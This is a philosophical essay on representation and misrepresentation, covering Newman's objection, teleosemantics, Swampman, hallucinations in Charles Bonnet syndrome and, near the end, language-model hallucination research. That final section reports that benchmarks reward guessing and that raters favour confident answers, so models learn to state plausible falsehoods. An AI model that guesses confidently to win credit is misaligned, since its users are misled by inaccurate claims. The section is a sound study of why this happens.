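Some claims about structure are informative despite Newman's theorem. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only that some relations of the right kind exist, so we know just the number of things. On the second, we know how the actual relations among things are structured, which tells us a great deal, even if we don't know which things they are. For example, saying that the coins on a table *touch* in a line tells us how they lie, but saying that some relation puts them in a line is trivial. The definition of structural correspondence doesn't specify which relations to consider, so researchers who look for structure in neural networks have to guard against trivial matches.

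Putnam's permutation argument uses the same freedom, but changes which things in the world the words stand for. He defines "cat*" and "mat*" so that whenever some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, the cats* are cherries and the mats* are trees. With suitable definitions for all other circumstances, "A cat* is on a mat*" is true exactly when "A cat is on a mat" is true. A whole language can be reinterpreted this way without changing the truth of any sentence. So if making the right sentences true were all that gave words their meaning, "cat" could equally well mean cat*. According to *the model theoretic argument*, Putnam was trying to reduce metaphysical realism to absurdity, and did not himself believe that reference is so indeterminate. Metaphysical realism is a view on which even an ideal theory of the world might be false.

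One reply is that "cat" refers to cats rather than cherries because cats cause people to say it. Putnam answered that this is just more theory, because one could reinterpret the word "cause" too. David Lewis objected that causation itself is supposed to fix reference, not a sentence about causation. Similarly, glue holds a chair together whether or not anyone has settled what "glue" means. Lewis's objection seems right, but it gives up the idea that a match is enough for representation.

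### Natural relations and usable ones

A theorist who wants to keep the match could count only relations that are really there. Bueno and Meier respond to Newman this way, using the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's idea of "founded" relations, which they understand as real, physical relations that people can experience. "Linked" would not qualify, because it is only a list of pairs. Lewis proposed something similar for language. In *Putnam's Paradox* he compares reference to the way "Jack the Ripper" might pick out whoever most closely fits the description, and adds that natural properties, such as being a cat, make better candidates than contrived ones, such as being a cat*.

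This restriction rules out the heap of sand, but it still leaves more than one match. The coins run dime, penny, nickel, quarter in order of diameter, but dime, penny, quarter, nickel in order of thickness. Being next in diameter and being next in thickness are both physical relations, and each puts the coins in a line like the street's. The restriction also doesn't determine which street the coins represent, or which end of it the dime stands for. Natural relations can be too widely shared to single anything out. For example, the same equation describes a swinging pendulum and an electric circuit.

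The sheet is so detailed that it may fit only one city. If so, requiring the matching features to be natural makes no difference to the original case. Ink lines and roads are natural enough to count, so the sheet would still represent London before anyone had seen it.

Shea objects that any restriction needs a reason behind it. Theorists appeal to representations to explain how a system manages to do things, so he counts only matches that could help to explain this. In *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) he had already argued that a system has to be able to use a match if the match is to give its states content. The book sets two conditions for a match that a system could exploit:

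1. The system's processing is systematically sensitive to the relation among the vehicles.
2. The things in the world, and the relation among them, matter for what the system has the function of doing.

Vervet monkeys' alarm calls provide an example of what the conditions exclude. The monkeys have different calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards are higher than snakes, so one can define a relation among the three calls that corresponds to "higher than". But a monkey that hears the eagle call responds to it without comparing it with the other calls, so the relation among the calls represents nothing.

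Rats may be different. While a rat is still deciding where to go, cells in its hippocampus that stand for places along a route fire one after another, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate each other. On Shea's account, the rat chooses the route whose sequence takes the least time. If so, its brain uses relations among cells to compare distances between places, as a traveller uses a map. This would be the kind of mechanism that Guest and Martin say nobody has found.

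Artiga describes a test for whether a system uses a match. The test is to make the relations among the vehicles correspond less well to the relations in the world, while each vehicle still goes with the right thing. If the system then does worse, it was probably using the relations. A cricket has cells that switch on when a bat's ultrasound reaches it. If a cell fires 50 times faster when on than when off, one can find a relation among sounds that corresponds to this. But the cricket could still escape if the cell fired 100 times faster instead, as long as it still switched on for bats.

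Even a layout that looks much like a map can fail the test. In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the visual field. One hypothesis is that this arrangement merely saves energy by keeping connections short. If so, we could move the cells around without changing their connections, and the animal would see as well as before.

Artiga nevertheless doubts that use makes map-like states special. Bees learn to associate a colour with nectar, and they do better when the connection in their brains corresponds to a lasting connection in the world. If a child paints all the flowers in a garden pink, bees that learn to look for pink will go hungry when the paint disappears. So a very simple kind of learning passes the test. Theorists can exclude it by adding conditions, such as requiring some part of the system to respond to the strength of the connection.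 But Artiga suggests that the added conditions may then explain the behaviour, rather than the use of structure as such.

If representation requires use, the sheet in the warehouse represents nothing while no system uses the ink. Once a visitor navigates by it, the sheet passes Artiga's test, because redrawing some of the lines would get her lost. Shea's theory is about states inside a system, so applying it to paper extends it a little. Shea's theory also depends on history more than it may appear to, because what matters to a system depends on its functions, and Shea explains these by what happened in the past.

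Perhaps matching a place isn't what makes a map represent it. *Scientific representation* distinguishes the means of representing from what representation consists in, and argues that similarity and isomorphism are only means. This fits an example from Shea, in which someone writes a list of names and stipulates that the size of the letters represents how tall the people are. The stipulation makes the sizes about heights even if they don't correspond to the heights, in which case the list is wrong. On this view, the sheet's match with London is an excellent means of representing the city, but the sheet doesn't represent it.

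### What does the map match?

It isn't clear how a sheet of paper could match London itself. In mathematics, an isomorphism is a one-to-one match between two structures, each with a specified set of objects and relations, and London doesn't come with such a specification. Wallace (2024), in *Learning to Represent*, argues that a model matches a physical system only relative to some other representation of that system. When we say that the sheet matches London, we are comparing it with our existing description of London in terms of junctions and roads.

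Wallace writes about theories in physics, but the idea applies equally to maps. It answers Newman's objection, because the description we already have specifies which relations to look at. It also seems circular, since it explains one representation in terms of another. Wallace accepts the circularity and argues that it is harmless, because explanations of meaning in language are circular in the same way. The statement that "Schnee ist weiss" is true in German if and only if snow is white is informative, but only to someone who already understands "snow is white".

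People still manage to learn new languages and theories. Students of general relativity first connect it with physics they know, such as Newton's account of the planets. Eventually they use the new theory directly and see Newton's as an approximation to it. A student's understanding of the theory consists in using it correctly. To explain this, Wallace imagines aliens with a better theory of gravity. They map the student's mathematics to their own and suppose that her symbols represent whatever the corresponding parts of their theory represent. If this interpretation makes better sense of what she does than any other, it is correct.

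Wallace's account therefore requires more than a match, because the mapping also has to make sense of what somebody does. Nobody has done anything with the sheet in the warehouse, so the aliens would have nothing to interpret.

Wallace also gives reasons to doubt cubefox's appeal to intention. A student who says that the metric tensor in general relativity represents the stress-energy of matter is wrong, whatever he intends, because physicists use it for something else. A person also can't intend a sheet to represent London unless she can already represent London in some other way. Wallace's own account is circular in a similar way, since the aliens' theory must already be about gravity before they can interpret the student's. This isn't a problem if we want to know what a particular theory or map represents, but it means the account can't explain how anything came to represent anything in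 the first place.

### What a symbol has been optimised to reflect

Demski tries to explain meaning without assuming a reader who already understands, and says he wanted something like a map that draws itself. In *Teleosemantics!* he proposes that a symbol means whatever it has been optimised to reflect accurately. The theory is broader than classical teleosemantics, because the optimiser may be natural selection, a learning brain, a person choosing her words or an algorithm that trains a neural network.

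His main target is the view that a map is about whatever it fits best. One problem is that some excellent fits are accidental. Another is that the view allows for only limited error. It works like sliding a transparent map over the territory until as much as possible lines up, then counting the remaining mismatches as mistakes. If errors left no position that fitted well, as might happen to the blindfolded person in Paris who believes he is in London, the beliefs would lose their meaning altogether.

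The best fit also depends on the whole map, so the meaning of one corner depends on the rest. Demski imagines someone who has no blank paper and writes a love letter on a map. If everything on the sheet counts as part of the map, the handwriting has to be read as very inaccurate roads. On Demski's theory, the marks can be treated separately, because a cartographer drew the roads to fit the city and the lover chose the words for another purpose. He claims only that the letter is somewhat harder for the best-fit view to explain. Defenders of that view could say that the sheet contains two representations, but they would then need a way to tell which marks belong to which.

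Lies are a problem for Demski's own theory. Someone who says "The sun is green today" to deceive has not optimised the sentence to fit the facts, yet it still means that the sun is green. Demski answers that society as a whole keeps words matched to the world by discouraging lies and correcting misuse. If he says "wire" when he means a hose, he is optimising the word to correspond to hoses, while society, a more powerful optimiser, keeps it corresponding to wires. So he does mean a hose, even though "wire" doesn't mean "hose".

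Whether the sheet in the warehouse represents anything on this theory depends on what "optimised" means. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, written in reply to a comment by James Diacoumis, Demski distinguishes two senses. Something is historically optimised if there was an optimiser in its past. It is structurally optimised if we can predict many of its features by supposing that it serves a purpose well, whatever its origin. An official map of London is optimised in both senses. The sheet is optimised only structurally, so it would seem to represent nothing if the theory requires historical optimisation.

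Demski tests the distinction on drifting gas. There is a great deal of gas in the universe, and its atoms pass through a vast number of arrangements. Somewhere, at some moment, they will presumably spell "1+1=2". The historical sense rules this out as a statement of arithmetic, because nothing arranged the atoms to be true or even to be legible. The structural sense seems to let it in. One might reply that the pattern doesn't look optimised after all, since anyone who expected messages from gas would nearly always be wrong. Demski thinks that this probably fails, because we have to be able to consider one patch of gas at one moment, and there the supposition of a message predicts the pattern very well. (He adds that he isn't sure about this, and that perhaps we should judge things in their context.)

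He concludes that we can choose the historical sense if we want the gas to mean nothing, or the structural sense if we don't mind its meaning something. But he doesn't discuss a problem with the structural sense. He had complained that how well a map fits depends on somebody's point of view, and the same complaint seems to apply here, because whether a pattern looks optimised depends on which suppositions an observer considers. The structural sense also does no better than the match at settling which of many similar streets four dots in a line represent, whereas the historical sense picks out the street that a cartographer went and looked at.

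History also separates cases in a way that seems sensible. Suppose a machine joins four labelled dots into a line at random, with a one in twelve chance of getting a particular street right. In one town, the first sheet happens to be right, but nobody looks at it. In another, a woman who knows the street prints sheets until one is right and keeps it. The two sheets may be physically identical, but only the woman's is historically optimised, because she selected it for its fit, even though she didn't draw the lines.

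### The man from the swamp

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing by chance a creature physically identical to himself. Swampman walks out, speaks English and seems to remember being in a seminar room a moment ago. Most people find it obvious that he has thoughts. But he has no evolutionary past and has learned nothing, so theories that base content on history, such as teleosemantics, imply that at first he isn't thinking about anything. Davidson accepted this. Many others regard Swampman as a counterexample to teleosemantics.

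David Papineau replies, as Demski reports it, that teleosemantics is a theory about the actual world, like the theory that water is H₂O. We can imagine a different chemical that behaves exactly like water, but this doesn't refute that theory. Likewise, the states in Swampman's head might do everything that beliefs do without being beliefs. Ruth Millikan supports treating representation this way because science needs kinds whose members resemble each other for a reason, so that what we learn about some of them holds for the rest. People's minds are alike because people share a history, while Swampman is like Davidson only because the thought experiment stipulates it.

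Another reply is that Swampman wouldn't be without thoughts for long because, as Demski points out, a brain is itself an optimiser. As soon as Swampman looks around, his brain starts to correct its picture of the swamp, and that picture acquires content even in the historical sense. The gas can't do this, because its pattern falls apart at once. The reply is sensible for Swampman's beliefs about the mud in front of him, but less satisfying for his apparent memory of the seminar room, which nothing in the swamp would correct.

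Demski also suggests, not very seriously, that the inventor of the thought experiment optimised Swampman. A reader defends the idea by arguing that nearly all the men chance could produce would talk nonsense, and that we are discussing a coherent one because someone picked him out. This argument confuses the story with the telling of it. A philosopher selected the description, but nothing in the story selected the man the way the woman selected her sheet.

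Diacoumis would drop the historical requirement but keep the producer and the consumer. On his view, a state has content if one mechanism produces it, another uses it, and the two now play the right causal roles. Swampman meets these conditions, so his thoughts have content from the start. The gas doesn't, because it has no mechanism that produces symbols. If someone read it, the content would be in the reader, and the gas would be an "empty vehicle". This view fits most people's judgments better than either sense of "optimised". Diacoumis admits that he may not be able to say which consumer counts. In classical teleosemantics, it is the one that figured in the history of selection. Without that history, several mechanisms might qualify equally well. Present roles also don't explain how Swampman could be thinking about one of Davidson's friends rather than that friend's identical twin, when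 he has met neither.

Richmond (2025), in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, offers a new defence of the thought experiment. He agrees with Millikan that we can't use Swampman as an example of something with representations, because whether he has any is in dispute. But Swampman can still show which facts scientists rely on when they explain behaviour by representations. To find out what a frog responds to, experimenters show it cardboard cutouts with only some of the features of a fly, and nobody objects that the cutouts aren't real flies. Similarly, Richmond takes away the history and asks whether the explanations still work.

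Richmond imagines sending Davidson to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, with neither team knowing which man it has. Both teams run the same kinds of experiments on memory and navigation and build models in terms of representations. Richmond sees no reason why the models of Swampman would predict his behaviour less well or be less useful to a doctor. If so, these explanations don't depend on a history of selection. And if representation is whatever makes such explanations succeed, we shouldn't define it by history.

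Some defenders of teleosemantics say that Swampman acquires a little history on his first morning. Richmond replies that we can send him to the laboratory sooner, before he has any. He adds that if a few minutes of learning are enough, it is unclear why theories of content need millions of years of evolution. This second reply has little force against Demski, who never required evolution in particular, but the first still applies.

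Richmond challenges his opponents to name something that explanations in terms of representations are supposed to achieve but couldn't achieve for Swampman. One candidate is explaining why Swampman's mental map fits the world. Davidson's memory of the way to his office matches the streets because he learned it by walking there, and Byrnes explains this kind of fit by predictive learning. Swampman's memory matches the streets by luck. Richmond sets this candidate aside because he is asking how a brain supports an ability, not how it acquired that ability. Separating the two questions is reasonable, but cognitive scientists ask both and use the word "representation" in answering both. Richmond's argument shows that history isn't needed to explain how a brain supports an ability, but it leaves open whether a notion of representation that includes history is better for explaining how the brain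 acquired it.

### Before and after someone uses the map

The table applies each proposal to the sheet in the warehouse. Several of the proposals are about words, brains or physics, so some of the verdicts depend on extending them to paper.

| What representing requires | Before anyone uses the sheet | After a visitor finds her way round London with it |
|---|---|---|
| Any structural correspondence | It represents London and countless other things | No change |
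| A correspondence between natural relations | It represents London, and any other place with the same layout | No change |
| An appropriate causal connection | It represents nothing | It represents London, if her dealings with the city supply the connection |
| Somebody's intention | It represents nothing | It represents London, because she takes it to |
| A correspondence that a system uses (Shea) | It represents nothing | It represents London |
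| A mapping that makes sense of what users do (Wallace) | It represents nothing | It represents London |
| Historical optimisation | It represents nothing | Nothing on her first walk, but London once she keeps or corrects the sheet because it fits |
| Structural optimisation | It represents London | No change |
| Present producer and consumer roles | It represents nothing | Her thoughts represent London, and the ink is a vehicle that they make use of |

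The theories disagree mostly about whether the sheet represents London before anyone uses it. Much of that disagreement is verbal by Chalmers's test, as it was between Byrnes and cubefox. They disagree much less about the sheet after the visitor's walk, because she can already think about London and can supply whatever the sheet lacked.

Nobody does this for Swampman's brain. Suppose some of his cells happen to match the streets of London, and he relies on them to walk from the station to Trafalgar Square. A theory that explains the sheet by the visitor's intentions can't explain these cells by Swampman's intentions, because we are trying to find out whether he has any. If his cells represent London on that first walk, it must be because of how they fit the city and how his brain uses them now.

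## What is a hallucination about?

A woman wakes at night and sees a grey figure standing by the bedroom door, but nobody is there. In his exchange with cubefox, Byrnes called a hallucinated ghost a clear case of no correspondence between map and territory. Most philosophers would agree that nothing in the room matches the figure, and would add that her experience is wrong because it represents a figure by the door.

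Both can be right, because correspondence and representation are different. A stain on the bedroom wall doesn't correspond to a figure by the door either, but the stain isn't mistaken. A state can be mistaken only if it presents the room as being some way that it isn't. Conversely, the accidental map of London matches the city, though many theories imply that it represents nothing. Byrnes used the two words interchangeably, which is harmless for his concept of socks, where both clearly apply.

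Byrnes could also describe the woman's mistake in terms of prediction. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* is a dialogue about what the philosophical problem of error means for research on neural networks. One reader comments that taking a cow for a horse at night is a mistake if the person confidently expects a flashlight to reveal a horse. Similarly, the woman may expect to touch the figure if she reaches out. This explanation works less well for people who know that they are hallucinating. In 1758 Charles Lullin, a retired magistrate with failing eyesight, looked out of his window and saw three men walk into the street fountain. As ffytche (2013) recounts in *The Hallucinating Brain*, Lullin's grandson, the philosopher Charles Bonnet, stressed that such visions need not be confused with reality. Lullin presumably didn't expect to find the men if he went outside, but it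 still looked to him as if they were there. Perhaps his visual system made a prediction that he overruled. But a prediction that men will come into view is itself about men, so someone who wants to avoid aboutness would have to restate it in terms of sensory inputs.

Lullin's experience was partly about real things, since the street and the fountain were there. Philosophers usually distinguish hallucinations from illusions, in which a real object looks different from how it is, as when a coat looks like a ghost. The line is not always sharp. Some patients see several copies of a real object, which ffytche notes could be called either illusions or hallucinations. The puzzle is what Lullin's experience of the men was about, because nothing in the street could have been them.

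### Objects that do not exist

Meinong would have said that the woman's experience is related to an object after all. On his view, an object can have properties without existing, so the ghost is grey and stands by the door, but it doesn't exist. Santa Claus and the planet Vulcan are also objects of this kind. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit, perhaps a planet, explained why the orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. He had already used irregularities in Uranus's orbit to work out where Neptune should be, and astronomers found it there in 1846. They never confirmed Vulcan, and in 1915 Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with general relativity.

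Meinong's view fits the way people talk. A child thinks of Santa and Le Verrier thought of Vulcan, and the thoughts differ because their objects do. Bertrand Russell objected that if an object has whatever properties we describe it as having, then "the existing golden mountain" must exist. Meinong's followers reply that a description can make an object golden but can't make it exist. This answers Russell's example, but it is hard to say which properties a description can give an object. Standing by the door seems an ordinary property, yet if the ghost really stood there, a visitor coming in would have to walk past it.

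Non-existent objects also don't help to explain why people think of them. Neptune's pull on Uranus is part of why Le Verrier came to think of Neptune, but Vulcan pulled on nothing. There are also too many of these objects. A Santa with eight reindeer is a different object from a Santa with nine, so if a child has never counted the reindeer, it is unclear which Santa she has in mind. A follower of Meinong can say that the child is thinking of a third Santa, with no definite number of reindeer. But she is presumably related to that Santa by the content of her thought, meaning how she conceives of Santa.

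### Content without an object

Most philosophers therefore hold that a hallucination has content but no object. The woman's experience is accurate only if there is a grey figure by the door. There isn't one, so the experience is inaccurate, and we don't need to find some other object for it to be about. This view rightly treats Le Verrier's thoughts about Neptune and Vulcan alike. Before anyone had looked, each thought was roughly that some planet in a certain region was disturbing another planet's orbit. He could not have discovered by reflecting on his thoughts that only one of them had a referent.

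However, a description in the thinker's mind isn't always enough to give the content. Saul Kripke pointed out that if a real detective turned out to have had all of Sherlock Holmes's adventures, this wouldn't show that Conan Doyle had written about him. Similarly, a bearded man at the North Pole who had secretly delivered presents for years would not be Santa if the people who told children about Santa had no connection with him. Vulcan is different because Le Verrier introduced it as the planet causing the extra turning of Mercury's orbit. If astronomers had found a planet that did this, they would have found Vulcan.

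This view also doesn't explain what gives the woman's brain state the content "a grey figure by the door". Supporters of phenomenal intentionality would say that the way the experience feels gives it that content, and defenders of teleosemantics would appeal to the functions of her visual system.

### Are seeing and hallucinating the same kind of state?

Disjunctivists reject an assumption behind this account, that the woman is in the same kind of mental state whether or not somebody is by the door. They hold that when she sees her sister there, her sister is part of the experience, so it could not have occurred without her sister. They think a hallucination of her sister is a different kind of state, even if the woman can't tell the two apart. The philosopher J. L. Austin supported this possibility by noting that a bar of soap can look just like a lemon, though they are different kinds of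 thing.

The main objection imagines a surgeon who stimulates the woman's brain to produce exactly the activity that occurs when she sees her sister, so that she hallucinates her sister. If that activity is enough for the hallucination, then whatever the hallucination consists in seems to be present when she really sees her sister too, and it would already explain how things look to her. M. G. F. Martin answers that there is nothing more to a hallucination, considered as an experience, than that the person can't tell by reflection that it isn't a case of seeing. This avoids the objection but says very little about what a hallucination is.

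Lullin's condition also makes Martin's description harder to apply. Doctors now call visual hallucinations in people with eye disease Charles Bonnet syndrome. According to ffytche, these patients see real objects as a blur, or not at all, but see hallucinated ones in perfect detail. Some of them could therefore tell they were hallucinating from the detail alone. A disjunctivist would have to say that they can't distinguish the hallucination from *clear* sight, which most of them no longer have.

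Gareth Evans and John McDowell defended a related view about thoughts, on which some thoughts about a particular thing are possible only if it exists. On this view, a child might only seem to herself to have such a thought about Santa. If the view also applied to Le Verrier, he would have had such a thought about Neptune but not about Vulcan, even though he reasoned the same way in both cases and spent years on Vulcan. A defender would naturally reply that he also thought that *some* planet was disturbing Mercury, and that this thought explains his work. But this thought has a content and no object, so disjunctivism about thoughts doesn't remove the need for such contents.

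### A state that fails to do its job

Functional accounts treat hallucinations as malfunctions, and so as errors. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares notions of representation from several fields. It argues that a purely informational notion is hard to apply to hallucinations, because it is unclear what input a hallucination would carry information about. One of its examples is people who see faces in electric outlets. Suppose an outlet produces the same activity as a face in the fusiform face area, a brain area that responds more to faces than to other things. On the informational notion, the activity represents "face or outlet". On a functional account, if the activity's job is to help identify other people, it represents a face and is wrong about the outlet.

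The same account fits the ghost, even though there is no outlet to be wrong about. The account also doesn't require a damaged visual system. *Charles Bonnet Syndrome* attributes these hallucinations to a relatively healthy brain that over-compensates for missing input, or adapts to it badly, so in Millikan's terms a Normal condition is absent.

Vulcan is harder, because no mechanism ever had the function of detecting it. A defender of functions can say that Le Verrier combined concepts, such as planet and orbit, whose functions came from real planets and orbits. They can treat Santa in much the same way, as a man who lives in the far north and brings presents. One reader of the dialogue on misrepresentation explains how a child comes to believe in Santa. What adults say about the world is usually true, so she learns to rely on it. Adults who conspire to pretend that Santa exists say much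 the same things as they would if he did, and the hypothesis that he exists is simpler. Her way of learning is therefore working normally when it produces the false belief. But this explains why she believes in Santa better than it explains what makes her belief a belief about Santa.

### Is Santa a story?

Another reader of the dialogue proposes that thoughts about Santa do correspond to a cultural idea. Someone who says Santa is a green furry creature that hates fun is wrong, and will make bad predictions about what other people say. On this view, beliefs about Santa carry information about the story, much as beliefs about horses carry information about horses.

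But a child can say "I think of Santa, not of the story", and she seems to be right. She expects a man to come down the chimney, not a story. If her belief were about a story, its object would exist, and she would have nothing to give up when she learned that Santa isn't real. Likewise, astronomers who looked for Vulcan searched the sky near the Sun for a planet, not for Le Verrier's hypothesis.

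The story may still help to settle which thoughts count as thoughts about Santa, even though it isn't what those thoughts are about. Two children can share beliefs about Santa without having met the same man, because they have heard versions of the same story. If a child says that Santa lives in the desert, has a venomous stinger and is closely related to spiders, we would conclude, as another commenter suggests, that she means a scorpion and has the name wrong. Le Verrier's publications helped in the same way to settle which thoughts were about Vulcan.

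Private hallucinations don't even have a story behind them. Every morning Lullin saw a man smoking a pipe and dressed exactly like him, but he could never see the man's face. Nobody had told him about this man, and there was no practice of talking about him. If aboutness required such a practice, the experience could not have been about a man with a pipe until Lullin described it.

### Scanning people while they hallucinate

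Bonnet thought that his grandfather had visions when something other than an outside object set in motion the nerve fibres used in ordinary vision. In 1998 ffytche and colleagues tested a modern version of this idea on patients with Charles Bonnet syndrome. The patients lay in a functional MRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, and pressed a button when a hallucination began and ended. When a patient hallucinated colours, faces or objects, activity rose in an area specialised for what they saw. Patients who hallucinated also had raised activity in these parts of the visual system between hallucinations. According to *Temporal course of auditory hallucinations*, the visual activity began 12 seconds before the patients perceived anything.

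This design was clever because the picture on the retina could not explain the timing. But the patients could hardly see, so the researchers couldn't locate each patient's specialised areas by showing them pictures. As ffytche explains, they had to use published locations from people with normal sight. In 2007 another team avoided this problem by studying a patient with schizophrenia who could see. They located the patient's own specialised areas and again found that the active ones matched the content of the hallucinations. *From Tones in Tinnitus to Sensed Social Interaction in Schizophrenia*, a review, reports the same correspondence for hallucinations that researchers induced in people with normal sight.

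Later work found that hallucinations activated areas throughout the visual system, not just the specialised ones. In *How do the blind 'see'?*, Hahamy, Wilf and colleagues (2020) recruited five blind or nearly blind people with the syndrome, 11 blind people who did not hallucinate and 13 sighted people. Three of the five could report their hallucinations as they happened. One saw a constant stream of people, animals, houses and patterns, and another saw the face of a man she didn't know. The researchers turned these reports into films and showed them to the sighted group, whose brain activity weakly resembled the activity during hallucinations (median correlation 0.2). Some of this resemblance may come from the act of reporting, since activity in blind people without hallucinations also slightly resembled the hallucination pattern (0.09) when they only responded to tones. The films were also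 imperfect copies, and some were much smaller than the hallucinations.

The conditions differed more clearly in timing. In early visual areas, activity began to build up on average 2.33 scanning intervals before the reported start of a hallucination, compared with 0.26 before the matching moment in the films. When blind people without hallucinations deliberately imagined faces, houses, objects and patterns, the spatial pattern of activity resembled that of the hallucinations (0.16), but the activity did not show the same early rise. The difference between hallucinating and deliberately imagining may therefore lie in how the activity starts. This finding needs to be replicated because only three people reported their hallucinations.

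One case doesn't fit the simple matching of area to content. Iaria, Fox and colleagues, in *Face Hallucinations and Neural Mechanisms*, studied a patient who hallucinated faces when looking at trees. Activity rose in several areas, but *Seeing faces*, a report on this patient, describes a significant decrease in the right fusiform face area. It is also unclear why only some people with eye disease hallucinate. The usual theory is that visual areas become more excitable when they lose their input. daSilva Morgan, Collerton and colleagues (2025), in *Visual cortical activity in Charles Bonnet syndrome*, compared 19 people who hallucinated with 18 who had similar eye disease but did not. Some of them took a test that measured how strong a magnetic pulse to the back of the head had to be for them to see a flash of light. The medians were 73% and 78% of the machine's maximum, not a significant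 difference. *Increased left fusiform surface area* finds visual areas involved in hallucinations in eye disease, Parkinson's disease and psychosis, but warns against simple generalisations because the mechanisms are so diverse.

### What a scan can tell us about content

These studies are good evidence about vehicles. Hallucinating a face and seeing one often involve activity in overlapping parts of the brain, so a hallucination isn't just a false belief about what is in front of one's eyes. A disjunctivist can accept this, because two states can involve the same brain area without being the same kind of state, and ffytche himself notes that activity in one region may reflect entirely different processes.

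The scans don't explain why the activity is about faces. Researchers call an area face-specialised because it responds more strongly when people look at faces, and they know that a patient hallucinated a face because the patient says so. The experiment links that report to activity in the area. The result would have been the same whether the activity represented "face", "face-like shape" or "two eyes above a mouth", so the disjunction problem remains.

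These hallucinations do count against the simplest causal account of content, on which a state is about whatever caused it. Hahamy and colleagues suggest that spontaneous activity in early visual cortex sets off the hallucinations. On the simplest account, the visions of the woman who saw houses and animals would then have been about her own visual cortex. A causal theorist could appeal to an earlier cause and say that a hallucinated face is about someone the patient once saw. But in a survey that ffytche cites, 46 of 60 patients found no personal relevance in their hallucinations, and he concludes that the visions are built from general-purpose parts of the visual system, not from memories of particular things. (A face can come from memory without the patient recognising it.) If ffytche is right, the patient clearly saw a face, but not the face of any particular person.

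### Why language models make things up

People also say that a language model "hallucinates" when it states a plausible falsehood. This differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Kalai exists, so these sentences have a referent and are false of him, unlike a vision of a man who isn't there. A DeepSeek model also credited Kalai with a Harvard dissertation he never wrote, "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning". That invented title is more like the name "Vulcan", which has no referent.

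Such errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text, usually by predicting each next word or part of a word. It can learn Albert Einstein's birthday because the date appears many times. It also learns that "was born on" usually precedes a date. If it has never seen a person's birthday, it has no pattern to work it out from, so a good predictor spreads its probability over the whole year. When it has to produce one date, that date will almost certainly be wrong. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid the error, but it would be very bad at predicting text.

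Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks, producing valid statements and recognising them. Imagine a test set that is half valid statements and half errors drawn at random. We use the model as a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors and |V| the number of valid statements. They prove that:

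rate of errors produced ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudged statements) − |V|/|E| − δ

The fraction |V|/|E| is small for birthdays, since each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures the overall error in the model's probabilities by comparing how often its own statements and the training statements pass the threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small. So if a model can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones, it will also produce false ones, even if all its training text was true.

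For arbitrary facts like these, one can estimate the amount of error from facts that appear exactly once in training. If a fifth of the birthdays do, roughly a fifth of the birthdays that come up next will be ones the model has never seen, and a base model should get at least about that share wrong. (A base model is one that has had only pretraining.)

Companies then train models further, partly to reduce such errors, but common tests reward guessing. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses and is right with probability p scores p points on average, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues (2025) found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people who rate answers in training often prefer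 confident, fluent ones, so a model can get higher ratings by sounding sure.

One remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and to take away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. If an answer has probability p of being right, guessing raises the expected score only if p − 9(1 − p) is above zero, so p must be above 0.9.

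### Signals for known and unknown names

A model may contain information about whether it can answer a question. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Javier Ferrando and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They found one direction in the models' internal activity that was active for names the model could give correct facts about, and another that was active for names it couldn't. When the researchers strengthened activity along the second direction, the chat version of the model refused questions it could normally answer. Strengthening activity along the first made it more likely to invent facts about unfamiliar names.

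*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a question activates features that lead the model to decline, and a familiar name suppresses them. The model answered that Michael Jordan played basketball but declined to name a sport for the made-up Michael Batkin. When the researchers switched on the features for a known answer, it answered that Batkin played chess. The mechanism also fails without interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. The researchers suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the tendency to decline, although the model couldn't recall any of his papers.

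### By whose standard is a false sentence wrong?

The sentence "Kalai was born on 15 June" is false by our standard, because English speakers have settled what its words mean. One speaker in the dialogue on misrepresentation compares a language model's false sentence to a false sentence in Wikipedia, which misrepresents only through its readers. He says the model is doing a good job by its own standard, which is predicting the next word.

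This is convincing for a base model. If it continues a flat-earth pamphlet with "the earth is flat", it has done what pretraining optimised it to do, and a true sentence would have been a worse prediction. Later training introduces other standards. When a checker rewards only correct answers to exam questions, a wrong date fails to do what earlier successful answers did. On Demski's theory, or Shea's, the standard then comes from the model's own history, as the foal's does. But when human raters reward answers that merely sound right, a persuasive falsehood can do what training rewarded. So there may be no single standard for everything a chatbot writes.

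A false sentence also needn't express a false state inside the model. DeepSeek-V3 gave a different birthday each time, which suggests that it had no stable information about the date, right or wrong. A student who bluffs in an exam also writes something false without believing it. The known-name signal is therefore a better place to look for an internal error than the sentence about the birthday. If training shaped the signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku to let an answer through only when the model had one, then the signal was wrong in the case of Karpathy's paper, by a standard that doesn't depend on any reader. If training only shaped it to respond to familiar names, it was right, because Karpathy's name was familiar, and the mistake came later. The two readings agree whenever the model recognizes a name and has the answer, so finding out which is correct would require knowing what training rewarded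 when the model recognized a name but didn't have the answer.

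## Can a vague impression be about something definite?

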